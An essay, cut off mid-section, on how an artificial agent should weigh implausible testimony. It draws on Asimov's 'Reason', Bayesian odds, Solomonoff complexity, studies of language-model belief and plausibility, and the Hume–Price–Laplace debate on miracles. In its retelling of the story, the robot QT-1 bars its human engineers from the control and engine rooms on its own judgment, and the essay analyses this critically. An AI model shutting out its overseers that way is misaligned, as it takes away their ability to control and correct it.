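# Can an artificial agent be persuaded of an explanation it finds implausible? Prior belief, testimony and belief revision in machines

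## A robot that does not believe its makers, and the ideas needed to judge it

An artificial agent is a machine or program that takes in information and uses it to answer or act. Much of that information is testimony, meaning reports that a person, document, tool or other system offers as true. Whether the agent believes a report depends partly on its prior probability for the claim (its prior, for short), which is how probable it considers the claim before the new evidence arrives, and partly on how it assesses the evidence and its source. A claim with a low prior is implausible to that agent, but it may still be true, and another agent with a different history may find it obvious.

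An agent must believe some reports it finds implausible if others are to teach it anything surprising, but anyone can mislead it if it believes every report. It is hard to say which implausible reports a reasonable agent should believe. Isaac Asimov gave an early and unusually clear example of the problem in "Reason", a short story published in *Astounding Science Fiction* in April 1941 and later collected in *I, Robot* (1950).

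### The case of QT-1

In Asimov's story "Reason", two engineers, Powell and Donovan, run a space station that gathers solar energy and beams it to Earth and other planets. Robots are meant to take over the work eventually. The two men assemble a new model, QT-1, on the station from parts that arrive by ship. When the story opens, the robot is a week old and has never left the station. Powell truthfully tells it that he and Donovan put it together. The literary essay *Asimov's “Reason”* (1997) quotes the robot's reply: "For you to make me seems improbable".

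Powell then tries to explain the background. He opens a panel on the stars and asks QT-1 what it thinks they are. From the engine room, the robot has seen a black material beyond the glass, with little gleaming dots on it, and beams that always go out from the station to the same dots. This is an accurate record of what it has observed. Powell explains that the blackness is empty space, that some of the dots are globes of energy millions of miles across, and that the beams feed distant worlds, including Earth, which has three billion people and is where he and Donovan come from. QT-1 asks whether he really expects it to believe such a "complicated, implausible hypothesis". Powell protests that these are facts. The robot answers that it will puzzle the matter out for itself, and leaves.

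That first doubt is hard to fault. QT-1 knows of a station, two men and some machines. Powell asks it to believe in an infinite emptiness, enormous burning globes and billions of unseen people, and his only evidence is his own word and a view through a window that would look the same if he were wrong. If QT-1 had believed him at once on that evidence, it would have believed him just as readily if he had been joking. The 1997 essay attributes the refusal to the robot's limited surroundings, which seems correct, though at this stage they limit its evidence rather than its reasoning.

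QT-1's later beliefs are much harder to defend. It starts from its own existence ("I, myself, exist, because I think") and the premise that no being can make another superior to itself, and concludes that the men cannot have made it. Its maker must be the Master, its name for the station's energy converter, which it believes created humans first, as the lowest type, then the simpler robots, and finally QT-1. It converts the other robots to this creed, bars the men from the control room and the engine room, and has an answer for all the evidence they present. A university teaching page, UNC Charlotte's *Rationalism vs. Empiricism*, classes QT-1 as a rationalist, who deduces conclusions from unquestioned assumptions, and the engineers as empiricists, who rely on observation. The rationalist label fits QT-1's creed better than its initial doubt, which reflected the fact that it had observed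 the station but not Earth. When it became confident in its creed, it no longer took that difference into account. Wecker (2020), in *A Flawed Ideal*, adds that an agent that builds its axioms from a narrow perspective may get no sign that its method is going wrong.

Then an electron storm approaches, which could throw the beam off target and burn populated parts of the Earth. The men cannot get to the controls. After the storm, they find that QT-1 held the beam steady throughout, though it believes it only kept the dials where the Master wanted them. Powell explains this by the Three Laws of Robotics, which govern every robot in these stories. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or let one come to harm, and because QT-1 is the better operator, it had to keep the men away from the controls. "Then what's the difference what he believes!" Powell concludes. QT-1 remains unconvinced,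 but the two men leave without warning their replacement about its creed, and Powell even thinks of sending later QT models to the station for QT-1 to convert.

### Believing, acting and saying

Whether QT-1 ever accepted what the men told it depends on what "accept" means. The word can mean believing a claim, acting on it, or saying it, and an agent can do one of these without the others.

*Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) defines belief as the attitude we have when we regard something as true. We can believe something without thinking about it, as most people believe at every moment that they have heads. Acting on a claim does not require believing it. *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* (Bratman, 1992) argued that practical reasoning also draws on what an agent takes for granted in a particular context, and that practical pressures can make it reasonable to take something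 for granted there that the agent does not believe. For example, an electrician who thinks a cable is almost certainly dead still treats it as live while she is handling it. She is not pretending, and her opinion has not changed, since she would still bet that the cable is dead. She can decide to treat it as live even though she could not simply decide to believe that it is.

Speech is even more loosely connected to belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes a Muscovite who in 1937 believes that Stalin's purges are morally wrong and keeps the opinion private. If someone forced him to praise the purges in public, a listener would learn about the political climate from his words, but very little about his mind.

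QT-1 never believes the engineers' account and keeps contradicting it, yet during the storm it acts just as an operator who believed in Earth would. Powell concludes that the robot's belief makes no difference. He is right about this task, because the dial readings require the same settings on either account. But the belief did matter when it led the robot to shut its makers out of the engine room. It would also have mattered if the storm had forced a choice that no dial registered, such as which of two regions to spare, because a robot that does not believe in cities would have no basis for choosing. An agent can hold a false belief and still behave correctly as long as its tasks don't depend on that belief.

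### Odds, evidence and pressure

To say whether a refusal to believe is reasonable one needs some account of how far a given report should move an agent. Bayes' rule supplies it, and is easiest to use in terms of odds. The odds on a claim *H* are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so that a probability of 1/4 makes odds of 1 to 3. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence *e* is how many times more probable *e* is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule, in the form that Simon Fraser University's *Bayes' theorem* sets out, is a single multiplication:

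$$\frac{P(H \mid e)}{P(\neg H \mid e)} = \frac{P(e \mid H)}{P(e \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}$$

The odds after the evidence equal the likelihood ratio times the odds before it. This follows from the more familiar version, P(*H* | *e*) = P(*e* | *H*)P(*H*)/P(*e*), because dividing it by the same equation for the claim's negation cancels P(*e*). Odds of *O* correspond to a probability of *O*/(1 + *O*).

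Suppose that QT-1 starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that the men built it, a probability of about 0.1 per cent. Powell reports that they did. Suppose also that he would be 100 times more likely to say this if it were true than if it were false. The new odds are 100 × 1/1,000, or 1 to 10, a probability of about 9 per cent. A second report, independent of Powell's and just as strong, multiplies the odds by 100 again to give 10 to 1, a probability of about 91 per cent. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* recommends using logarithms to see how strong a piece of evidence is, since they turn the multiplication into addition. In powers of ten, the robot starts at −3, moves to −1 after the first report and reaches +1 after the second. Each report adds 2, though only the second takes the robot from disbelief to belief.

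After the first report, QT-1 would still say, correctly, that it thinks the story is false. But it would have shifted its odds a hundredfold, as much as the evidence warranted. An observer therefore cannot tell from a refusal alone whether an agent weighed a report or ignored it. The observer also has to know how likely the agent thought the story was before the report.

The example also assumes that the two reports are independent. The second report multiplies the odds by the full factor of 100 only if, whether the claim is true or false, Powell's report does not change the chance of hearing it. Donovan's report is unlikely to meet this condition, because he shares Powell's quarters and employer and would very likely join in if Powell were telling a tall story. In the extreme case, where he would back Powell up whatever the truth was, his report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the odds stay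 at 1 to 10.

The same likelihood ratio distinguishes evidence from pressure. Evidence for a claim is more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. Pressure, such as repetition, anger, threats or a confident tone, pushes an agent towards agreement about equally hard either way, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it should leave the odds roughly unchanged. A man who keeps insisting even when it harms him does give a little evidence that he is sincere, and an agent may fairly count that once, but not again each time he raises his voice. In Asimov's story, the human Donovan begins to wonder whether QT-1 might be right about everything. He says this is because the robot sounds so confident, but he has learned nothing new about the station or the stars.

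Pressure can also change what an agent says without changing what it believes, as it did with the Muscovite, and someone who hears only the agent's words cannot tell this from persuasion.

### What a language model is, and where its prior lies

Most recent experiments on machine belief use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Given some text, a language model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A token is a word or a piece of one. The program writes an answer by selecting a token, adding it to the text and repeating the computation. The probabilities depend on a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, developers run the model on an enormous amount of text, compare its predictions with the tokens that actually follow, and adjust the weights slightly each time to make those tokens more probable. Further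 training turns the text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. The weights normally stay fixed when people use the model.

A language model's equivalent of a prior therefore lies in its trained weights, and its new evidence lies in the prompt, which is the text it receives, including the conversation so far and any documents or search results. In-context updating is a change of answer that comes from the prompt while the weights stay the same. The weights contain no list of claims with odds beside them, so researchers estimate a prior by asking the model about a claim without giving it any evidence, though the wording of the question can shift the answer. The weights also determine how much a given document or speaker changes the model's answer, so training fixes both the prior and, in effect, the likelihood ratios. In QT-1's case, Powell's speech would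 be the prompt, and whatever the robot brought to the conversation would be the weights. The parallel is loose. QT-1 had seen one station for one week, whereas a language model's weights come from text in which stars, engineers and the Earth are commonplace, so quite different claims will seem implausible to it.

### In what sense a model believes

Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a belief. On a representational view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, a believer has a mental representation of the claim that it can use to draw inferences and work out how to get what it wants. On a dispositional view, to believe a claim is to be disposed to act as though it were true, and the internal machinery matters less. The encyclopedia illustrates this second view with Rudolfo, an alien who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems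 natural to credit him with beliefs about filing deadlines and field goals before anyone has looked inside his head.

Work on language models often adopts a relative of the dispositional view because researchers can readily observe behaviour. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) attributes a belief to a system to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by modelling it as an agent with that belief. In this working sense, machine belief is a matter of degree, and a single answer is weak evidence of it because the prediction has to succeed over many answers and decisions.

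Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested the idea directly. They used three kinds of problem, each with two possible answers: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a certain player in the hidden-role game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. For each of 500 cases of each kind, they asked a model for 16 different outputs. Some were probabilities, and others were decisions, such as whether to test the patient or take a bet at stated odds. They then fitted a statistical model that reduces all the answers on a case to one number between 0 and 1, the hidden degree of belief. The statistical model assumes that as this number grows, the chance of a given decision either only rises or only falls.

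If a language model's answers were inconsistent with one another, no single number representing its hidden belief could reconstruct them. Smolin and Wilder inferred this number from the probability answers alone and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with about half for guessing, and accounted for roughly 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. Weaker models did much worse. Adding a second hidden number per case brought no detectable improvement. Simply asking for a probability also measured the hidden belief fairly well, especially in the stronger models, which is useful because many experiments rely on such requests.

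This is good evidence that "belief" is a useful word for strong models on narrow problems like this one, with one binary unknown and all the relevant information in the prompt. The evidence concerns whether a model's answers about the same case agree, which is different from whether its beliefs stay stable when the context changes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* is much less encouraging about stability. It argues that models' beliefs depend far more on context than those of humans or animals, and that models readily read a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. The two findings are compatible, because a model can be coherent about a patient within one prompt and equally coherent, with a different opinion, within another. Smolin and Wilder also found that beliefs shift meaningfully while a model reasons through a problem. They conclude that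 it will sometimes be useful to ask what a particular instance believes, meaning the model together with the text now in its context, as well as what the underlying model believes.

Whether any of this amounts to belief in a fuller sense is disputed. A representationalist can grant all of these figures and still ask whether anything inside the model plays the role of a stored representation. Smolin and Wilder work with the interpretationist view, on which successful prediction is all there is to having a belief, but they leave open whether it is correct. This working sense of belief still distinguishes a change of belief from a change of wording. A model that has come to believe a report should give different probabilities, draw different inferences and take different bets, even when answering questions that never mention the report. A model that repeats the report when asked but otherwise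 carries on as before has changed only what it says.

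## What makes an explanation implausible

An explanation is implausible to an agent when it has a low prior given everything else the agent believes, so two agents who both reason well, such as Powell and QT-1, can disagree about it. Research on language processing uses the word similarly. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) treats plausibility as a matter of degree, which depends on context and on what is likely to happen in the world rather than what is likely to appear in text. Plausibility also does not carry over reliably between general and particular claims. It is plausible that a person gives birth but not that a man does, and plausible that a baby fits inside a shoebox but not that a person does.

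### Impossibility and unfamiliarity

*Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) sorts events into four categories, illustrated by ways of chilling a drink. Chilling it with ice is probable, and with snow improbable. Chilling it with fire is impossible because it would break a law of nature. Chilling it with yesterday is inconceivable because a day is not the kind of thing that could chill a drink in any world.

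In Bayesian terms, an improbable claim has a low prior that evidence can raise, while a contradiction has a prior of zero, which no likelihood ratio can raise. A claim that breaks a supposed law of nature should have a prior above zero, because the agent may be wrong about the law. If the agent is 99.9 per cent sure of the law, it can assign at most 0.1 per cent to everything the law forbids. When QT-1 first hears that the men built it, it calls the idea improbable. It later treats "no being can make another superior to itself" as beyond question, which reduces the idea's probability to zero, although the robot has observed no new evidence against it.

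An explanation can also be unfamiliar without being implausible. Few people have ever wondered whether some library in Norway owns a book with a tea stain on page 47, but anyone would find the suggestion plausible. Conversely, dragons are familiar, but nobody expects to meet one. A learner that gets its beliefs from text is especially likely to confuse familiarity with plausibility, because people tend to write about what is unusual. Lepori and colleagues note that the internet overrepresents unlikely events and has innumerable pages about fantastical worlds.

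### Do Earth's billions make the engineers' story complex?

Whether complexity justifies QT-1's disbelief in the engineers' story depends on how we measure complexity. The argument in QT-1's defence is that, to an agent that does not already know about Earth, the story is an enormously complex hypothesis, because it brings in a whole planet, billions of people and an advanced technology to account for one robot on one station. Such a hypothesis needs an extraordinary amount of evidence, more than two men on a space station can provide.

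Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit the facts equally well, often takes the form of a warning against multiplying entities. If that means counting things, the defence succeeds easily. But the mathematician Ray Solomonoff worked out a more exact version in the 1960s, and it measures something else. It treats a hypothesis as a computer program that outputs the agent's observations, coded as a string of zeros and ones. A program *p* that is ℓ(*p*) bits long gets a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ(*p*)</sup>, which is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. The prior for a string of observations *x* is the total weight of all the programs whose output begins with *x*:

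$$M(x) = \sum_{p \,:\, U(p) \text{ begins with } x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

*U* is the computer that runs the programs. The weights add up to at most 1 if no program is the beginning of another.

Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so ten extra bits reduce it by a factor of 1,024. That is close to the 1-to-1,000 odds in the earlier example, where QT-1 doubted that the men had built it. A report with a likelihood ratio of 100 offsets about 6.6 bits, and two independent reports of that strength offset about 13.

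A program's length is a poor guide to how much it produces. A program that prints every whole number up to a billion takes a line or two. A program that prints just twenty of those numbers, picked at random, is much longer because it has to contain them, at about 30 bits each, or 600 bits in all. Similarly, a program for the engineers' universe must contain its laws and starting conditions. If stars, planets and people follow from these, the program needs no extra lines for them, however many there are.

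A larger universe does make a hypothesis more complex, because the program must also specify which part of the universe the agent is observing. Picking one place out of *N* takes about log<sub>2</sub>*N* bits. For a billion places that is 30 bits, which lengthens the odds against the hypothesis by a factor of a billion. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior (2002) adds a similar penalty by counting the logarithm of a program's running time as well as its length. But if only the station exists, the program must specify the machines, the robots and two talking men directly, and that would take vastly more than 30 bits. Chance events also add bits if the observations depend on how they turned out. Even so, three billion people do not make the engineers' story three billion times as complicated as a story about one person.

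QT-1's first doubt can still be reasonable on this measure, for another reason. The laws and starting conditions add a fixed length to the description, and they shorten it overall only when the agent has enough observations for them to explain. A short list of regularities covers everything QT-1 has seen in its week on the station. Suppose that the engineers' physics takes 5,000 bits more to state than such a list, but that each day of observation then takes 100 fewer bits to describe, because the physics predicts details that the list would have to record one by one. The physics becomes the shorter description after 50 days, and QT-1 has had seven. The complexity of an explanation, like its plausibility, also depends on what the agent already believes. Powell already believes in gravity, stars and Earth, so one more robot factory adds very little to his description of the world.

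### Is the Master simpler?

"The Master made everything" is much shorter than any summary of astronomy because the listener supplies the idea of a mind with powers and purposes. That idea would be very hard to write as a program. The program would have to specify what the Master wants and how this leads to beams in these directions and to two men who eat, sleep and talk about Earth.

QT-1 never explains why the Master wants the beams sent in these particular directions. When Donovan demands a better account, QT-1 answers that the Master sends them for his own purposes, which robots must not probe. That answer would fit beams in any other direction just as well. A program for the robot's creed must therefore contain both the list of beam directions and the Master, which makes it longer than the list alone. The simplest hypothesis for a week-old robot is that the station works in certain regular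 ways and that nobody on board has yet shown QT-1 where it came from. This is simpler than both the engineers' story and QT-1's own.

This argument has a weakness, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for "Master", the creed could be stated in a short program. The choice of language matters less as observations accumulate, since a translator of fixed length lets a program in one general-purpose language run in another. After one week, however, the translator may well be longer than the difference in length between the two hypotheses. A robot with a ready-made notion of purpose and none of gravity might find the Master simpler. It is also mathematically impossible to write a program that always finds the shortest description. Solomonoff's prior shows that counting planets is the wrong way to measure complexity, but it cannot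 give QT-1 an exact figure for how implausible the engineers' story should be.

### Why a fuller story can convince more and be less probable

Adding a detail to a claim can never make it more probable. This is the conjunction rule:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \le P(A)$$

Suppose a dial on the station starts to misread. The probability that a cable is faulty is 10 per cent. If the cable is faulty, the probability that last week's repair damaged it is 30 per cent. The fuller explanation, that the repair damaged the cable, has a probability of 3 per cent. The engineers then learn that the trouble began the morning after the repair. The chance of this timing is 90 per cent if the repair damaged the cable and 5 per cent if the cable failed for some other reason. The chance of this timing given a faulty cable, whatever the cause, is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 30.5 per cent.

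The fuller explanation is so satisfying because it makes the timing about three times as probable as the plain one does. The evidence has narrowed the gap between them, but the plain one is still more probable. Multiplying each prior by the chance of the timing gives 0.0305 for a faulty cable and 0.027 for a cable damaged in the repair. An agent that looks for the explanation that would make the facts least surprising will choose the fuller one, and may not notice that it hasn't chosen the one more likely to be true.

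Professional forecasters can judge two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. In *Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of forecasters how probable it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group how probable it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, even though two events can't be more probable together than either is alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the break and so made it easier to imagine.

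The rule doesn't revive the case against Earth merely because Powell's story is full of detail. A detail makes a story less probable only if it could have been otherwise. One that follows from the rest of the story has a conditional probability of 1, so it leaves the story's probability unchanged, just as it needs no extra lines in a program.

The philosopher Peter Lipton, in *Inference to the Best Explanation* (1991), called an explanation "likely" if it is probably true and "lovely" if it would, if true, give us a great deal of understanding. The explanation that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power is very likely but not at all lovely. A conspiracy theory can be unlikely but still lovely because it traces many unrelated events to one hidden source. QT-1's creed is lovely in the same way, since it uses one maker and one plan of improvement to account for everyone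 on the station and for the robot's place above the others. Lipton nonetheless thought that loveliness is a guide to likeliness, and that scientists rightly use it as one. If he is right, an agent should count loveliness in a claim's favour, but it still has to check the claim's prior.

Bas van Fraassen objected in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989) that we can only compare the explanations we have thought of, and the best of these may be the best of a bad lot. To believe it, we need a further reason to think that the true explanation is among them. Suppose that QT-1 gives the engineers' story a probability of 0.1 per cent and the Master explanation 1 per cent, and leaves the remaining 98.9 per cent for explanations it has not thought of. The Master explanation is then ten times as probable as the engineers' story, but still almost certainly false. Lipton replied that scientists could not rank theories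 reliably unless their background beliefs were largely true, and that such beliefs also lead them to think of good candidates. This reply has some force for a science with a long record of success, but none for a robot with a week's experience and two candidate explanations.

### Can language models tell the improbable from the impossible?

An agent that cannot tell an improbable report from an impossible one has no good way to decide which surprising reports to investigate further. Kauf et al. (2023) found that language models were good at distinguishing possible events from impossible ones, but weaker at distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. Two studies from 2025 examined whether models can tell improbable events from impossible ones, and their findings appear to disagree.

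Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, gave several dozen models pairs of sentences that differed in one word. These were base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training as assistants. A model succeeded on a pair if it gave the possible sentence a higher probability than the impossible one. One set of English sentences began "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" and ended in "doctor", "guest", "medication" or "stamp". A guest could discover a cure, though it would be unusual, whereas a medication or a stamp could not. But "medication" fits the topic and "guest" does not. With 154 pairs for each comparison, the least and most accurate models scored as follows, where guessing would give 50 per cent:

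| Possible ending | Against an impossible ending off the topic ("stamp") | Against an impossible ending on the topic ("medication") |
|---|---|---|
| Typical ("doctor") | 95.5–100% | 85.8–98.1% |
| Unusual and off the topic ("guest") | 68.4–84.5% | 16.8–42.6% |

In the hardest comparison, every model preferred the impossible sentence more often than not. Larger models were no better. Gemma-2-9B, with nine billion weights, had the lowest score, and a version of BLOOM with 1.7 billion had the highest. Ten models of different sizes, tracked through their training, improved on the other comparisons but never rose above chance on this one. No model beat chance on 57 Mandarin pairs of the same kind either.

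Lepori and colleagues examined the models' activations, the long lists of numbers that represent each token at each layer. They recorded the activations at the final full stop for pairs of sentences from different categories, such as an improbable event and an impossible one. They subtracted one list from the other in each pair and averaged the differences over many pairs, which gave a direction in the space of activations. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence's activations lay further along that direction.

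They derived the directions from sentences about physical impossibilities, such as baking a cake inside a freezer, and tested them on other collections, including biological impossibilities such as a person born with wings. In models with at least two billion weights, the directions separated every pair of categories in the tests at least as well as sentence probabilities did. Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026) reports an accuracy of roughly 85 per cent in separating improbable from impossible events, one of the closest pairs. This distinction was also the last to appear during training, and young children find it hard too.

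The directions also tracked people's uncertainty. All participants said it was possible to stay awake for five hours, 53 per cent said the same of five days, and 5 per cent of five years. A simple statistical model that used the directions in Gemma-2-9B estimated 94, 67 and 25 per cent. When it used sentence probabilities instead, its estimates were nearly the same for all three durations, at 59, 63 and 60 per cent.

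Both findings can hold because they concern different quantities. The probability a model gives to a sentence is the probability of that text, which depends on the topic and how common the words are, as well as on whether the event could happen. The word "medication" is more probable after "cure" and "disease", regardless of who can discover things. Lepori and colleagues retested the kind of sentence pairs that Michaelov and colleagues had used. The internal directions reliably separated the sentences in each pair, while the probabilities were "systematically misled".

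The retest explains the failure well, but it does not show that models can always make the finer distinction. Lepori and colleagues class a medication that discovers a cure as inconceivable, while Michaelov and colleagues call it impossible. Models learn to separate inconceivable events from all others first. Neither study used very large models or asked assistants for their considered opinion. Still, the probability a model assigns to a sentence as text is a poor measure of its prior for the event described.

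A model may also hold information internally without using it in its answers. Lepori and colleagues have preliminary evidence that the directions do affect behaviour. When they added the "impossible" direction to the activations of a small Gemma model, it suggested measuring furniture with a telescope instead of a tape measure. Lee (2026) reports less encouraging results in *When Language Describes the Impossible*. Another small Gemma model, asked to sort 85 statements into coherent, contradictory, paradoxical and underdetermined, chose the right label 55.3 per cent of the time and called 58 of them paradoxes. A probe (a simple classifier that reads the activations) separated coherent statements from the rest with an accuracy of 0.79, averaged over the two groups. Lee cautions that a successful probe does not show that the model uses what the probe finds.

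In *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, De Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap with 25 pairs of short stories. In one version of each story, an event contradicts what came before, as when a strict vegetarian orders a cheeseburger. Probes detected the contradiction about 80 per cent of the time at the sentence where it occurred. But when the researchers asked the models to rate each story's coherence out of 7, one version of the Qwen model gave the coherent stories 6.63 on average and the incoherent ones 6.61. The best model, a large version of Llama, gave 6.47 and 4.61. Models also detected a rainstorm in the desert more readily than a vegetarian with a cheeseburger, a difference that human readers do not show. The rainstorm conflicts with general knowledge from training, whereas the cheeseburger conflicts only with an earlier detail in the story. These models'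 judgements of implausibility seem to depend more on their weights than on the text in front of them.

Plausibility can also distort how a model judges an argument. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) examined the activations of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and found signs that shared directions represent both whether a conclusion follows and whether it is believable. A model that confuses the two may judge a sound explanation to be badly reasoned because it finds the conclusion implausible.

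## When a report should overcome a low prior

An agent that finds a report improbable but possible must still work out how much testimony should change its mind. Philosophers and mathematicians worked out much of the answer in a dispute about miracles. The dispute began in 1748, when the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked, in section X of his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*, what it would take for a reasonable person to believe that a dead man had come back to life. His critics used examples involving lottery tickets and coloured balls instead, for which the probabilities could be calculated.

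### Hume's maxim

Hume, in *Of Miracles*, reasons as follows:

1. A wise person proportions belief to the evidence, and evidence about matters of fact comes from experience. A hundred cases on one side and fifty on the other leave us in doubt, but a hundred against one make us fairly sure.
2. Our trust in testimony also comes from experience. We believe witnesses because we have found that reports usually match the facts. We trust them less when they are few, contradict one another, stand to gain, or insist too violently.
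3. When a witness reports something unusual, our experience of witnesses counts for the report and our experience of the world counts against it. The more unusual the event, the less the testimony is worth.
4. A miracle violates a law of nature, and we recognise a law only where experience has been uniform. Experience therefore gives as full a proof against any miracle as experience can give of anything.
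5. So no testimony establishes a miracle unless "its falsehood would be more miraculous" than the event itself.

If a man says he saw someone rise from the dead, Hume asks whether it is more probable that the man is lying or mistaken, or that it happened, and rejects whichever would be the greater miracle.

Hume accepts that a reasonable person who follows this rule will sometimes reject the truth. He says that an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost "reasoned justly", although water does freeze. In a footnote he adds that frost did not contradict the prince's experience, because the prince had never seen Russia in winter, and that fairly strong testimony could have made it credible to him. QT-1, which has never seen Earth, is in a similar position.

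The maxim compares two improbabilities, and commentators disagree about which two. Hume's critic John Earman, in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), assesses both after we have heard the testimony. The maxim then means that we should believe a report if it is more likely to be true than false, which he calls an unhelpful tautology. Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, thinks Hume means to compare how often testimony of this kind is false with how improbable the event is, both of which we can estimate before hearing the testimony. Millican's reading is more useful to test because it gives the agent a rule that it could follow and that might turn out to be wrong.

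Earman also objects to the fourth step, because if uniform experience made a law certain, no scientist could ever learn that a supposed law was false.

### Price's newspaper

Richard Price, a Welsh minister and mathematician, had Thomas Bayes's essay on probability published after Bayes died. He later replied to Hume in the last of his *Four Dissertations* (1767). *The True Title of Bayes’s Essay* (2013) describes this reply as a direct probabilistic challenge to Hume's argument.

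Price denied that experience ever proves a law completely. If a die has shown the same face a million times, we should expect that face next time, but we have no reason to think that the die will never show another. His main argument, however, was about testimony. Suppose a newspaper that is right two times in three reports nine uncommon events, such as a woman giving birth to triplets or lightning killing a man. Each event is much rarer than a mistake in the newspaper, so on Hume's rule a reader should reject all nine reports. That would mean rejecting six true reports to avoid three false ones. Lotteries are a stronger example, because any particular result is enormously improbable before the draw, yet we believe an ordinary report of it.

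Price concluded that "improbabilities as such do not lessen the capacity of testimony to report truth". He thought that if an honest witness is mistaken one time in ten, we should be 90 per cent confident in whatever the witness reports, whether the odds against it were 2 to 1 or 99 to 1.

Millican points out that Price confuses the chance that a witness faced with a fact will report it correctly with the chance that a report is correct, given that the witness has made it. Price's newspaper example assumes the second quantity by stipulating that two thirds of the paper's reports of uncommon events are true. A reader who had checked its past reports of triplets would need no further calculation. Usually, though, we know only roughly how often a source gets things right, and we have to work out from that how likely a particular report is to be true.

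### Laplace's tickets and balls

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace did the calculation for two cases in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814). In the first, someone draws one ticket from 1,000 numbered tickets, and a witness who is right nine times in ten announces number 79. In the second, someone draws one ball from an urn that holds 999 black balls and one white one, and the same witness announces that it is white. The reported event has a prior of 1 in 1,000 in both cases.

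Either the witness reported the event correctly, or the event did not happen and the witness reported it anyway. Laplace assumes that a witness who gives a false number is equally likely to give any of the 999 wrong ones.

| | Ticket 79 | White ball |
|---|---|---|
| It happened, and the witness says so | 1/1,000 × 9/10 = 9/10,000 | 1/1,000 × 9/10 = 9/10,000 |
| It did not happen, and the witness says it did | 999/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/999 = 1/10,000 | 999/1,000 × 1/10 = 999/10,000 |
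| Probability that it happened, given the report | 9/10, or 90% | 9/1,008, or about 0.9% |

Both reports start from odds of 1 to 999, but they differ in how the witness can be wrong. A witness who gets the ticket wrong has 999 false numbers to choose from and will hardly ever choose 79, whereas a witness who gets a black ball wrong can only say "white". The report of ticket 79 therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ (0.1/999), or 8,991, while the report of a white ball has a ratio of only 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9.

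Hume and Price were each right about one of these cases. Let *p* be the prior of the event and *e* the witness's rate of error. The report of a white ball is more likely true than false if

$$p(1-e) > (1-p)e, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad e < p$$

This is Hume's maxim as Millican reads it: the witness must be wrong less often than white balls turn up, or less than one time in 1,000. With *N* tickets, *p* is 1/*N*, and the witness spreads his errors over *N* − 1 numbers. The condition becomes

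$$\frac{1}{N}(1-e) > \frac{N-1}{N} \times \frac{e}{N-1}, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad e < \frac{1}{2}$$

The number of tickets cancels out, so the report of any witness who is right more often than not is enough to overcome the low prior, as Price thought. But Price also applied his principle to a ball drawn from a heap of 99 white balls and one black. He claimed that if a witness who is right nine times in ten reports a black ball, the odds are 9 to 1 that it was black. The correct odds are 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11, a probability of about 8 per cent.

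Millican credits Hume with an early grasp of what is now called the base rate fallacy, judging a test result without considering how common the condition is. Suppose a disease affects one person in a million and a test for it is wrong one time in 1,000. About 1,000 healthy people will test positive for each person who has the disease, so a patient who tests positive should still be almost certain of being well.

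The number of ways to be wrong matters only because errors are usually spread across them. Laplace shows this by giving the witness a stake in number 79. Suppose that when he gives a false number he now picks 79 one time in nine, instead of one time in 999. The probability that 79 was drawn falls from 90 per cent to 7.5 per cent, although there are as many wrong numbers as before. An agent therefore has to estimate the chance of receiving this particular false report. Earman explains that two modern commentators, Gillies and Sobel, read Hume's maxim in nearly this way, comparing the prior of the event with the prior of a false report of it. The ticket passes this test (10 in 10,000 against 1 in 10,000), and the white ball fails (10 in 10,000 against 999 in 10,000). Earman replies that passing is necessary but not sufficient, since an event can be slightly more probable than a false report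 of it and still have a probability of no more than one half after the report. He also doubts that Hume meant this, but the test is a good correction to Hume.

Some miracles may fit the ball example and others the ticket example. If a witness reports that a man walked across a lake, the only alternative may be that the lake was empty and the witness misperceived it. But the witness might instead have seen a man hanging from a balloon by wires, and different sights would lead to different mistakes. Earman thinks such details determine whether an event's improbability weakens the testimony for it. He finds some truth in the Roman saying Hume quotes, "I should not believe such a story were it told me by Cato". For any fallible witness there is a story too improbable to believe on that witness's word, at least where a mistake can take only one form. But for any story with a prior above zero,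 a sufficiently accurate witness could overcome that prior.

### Witnesses who agree

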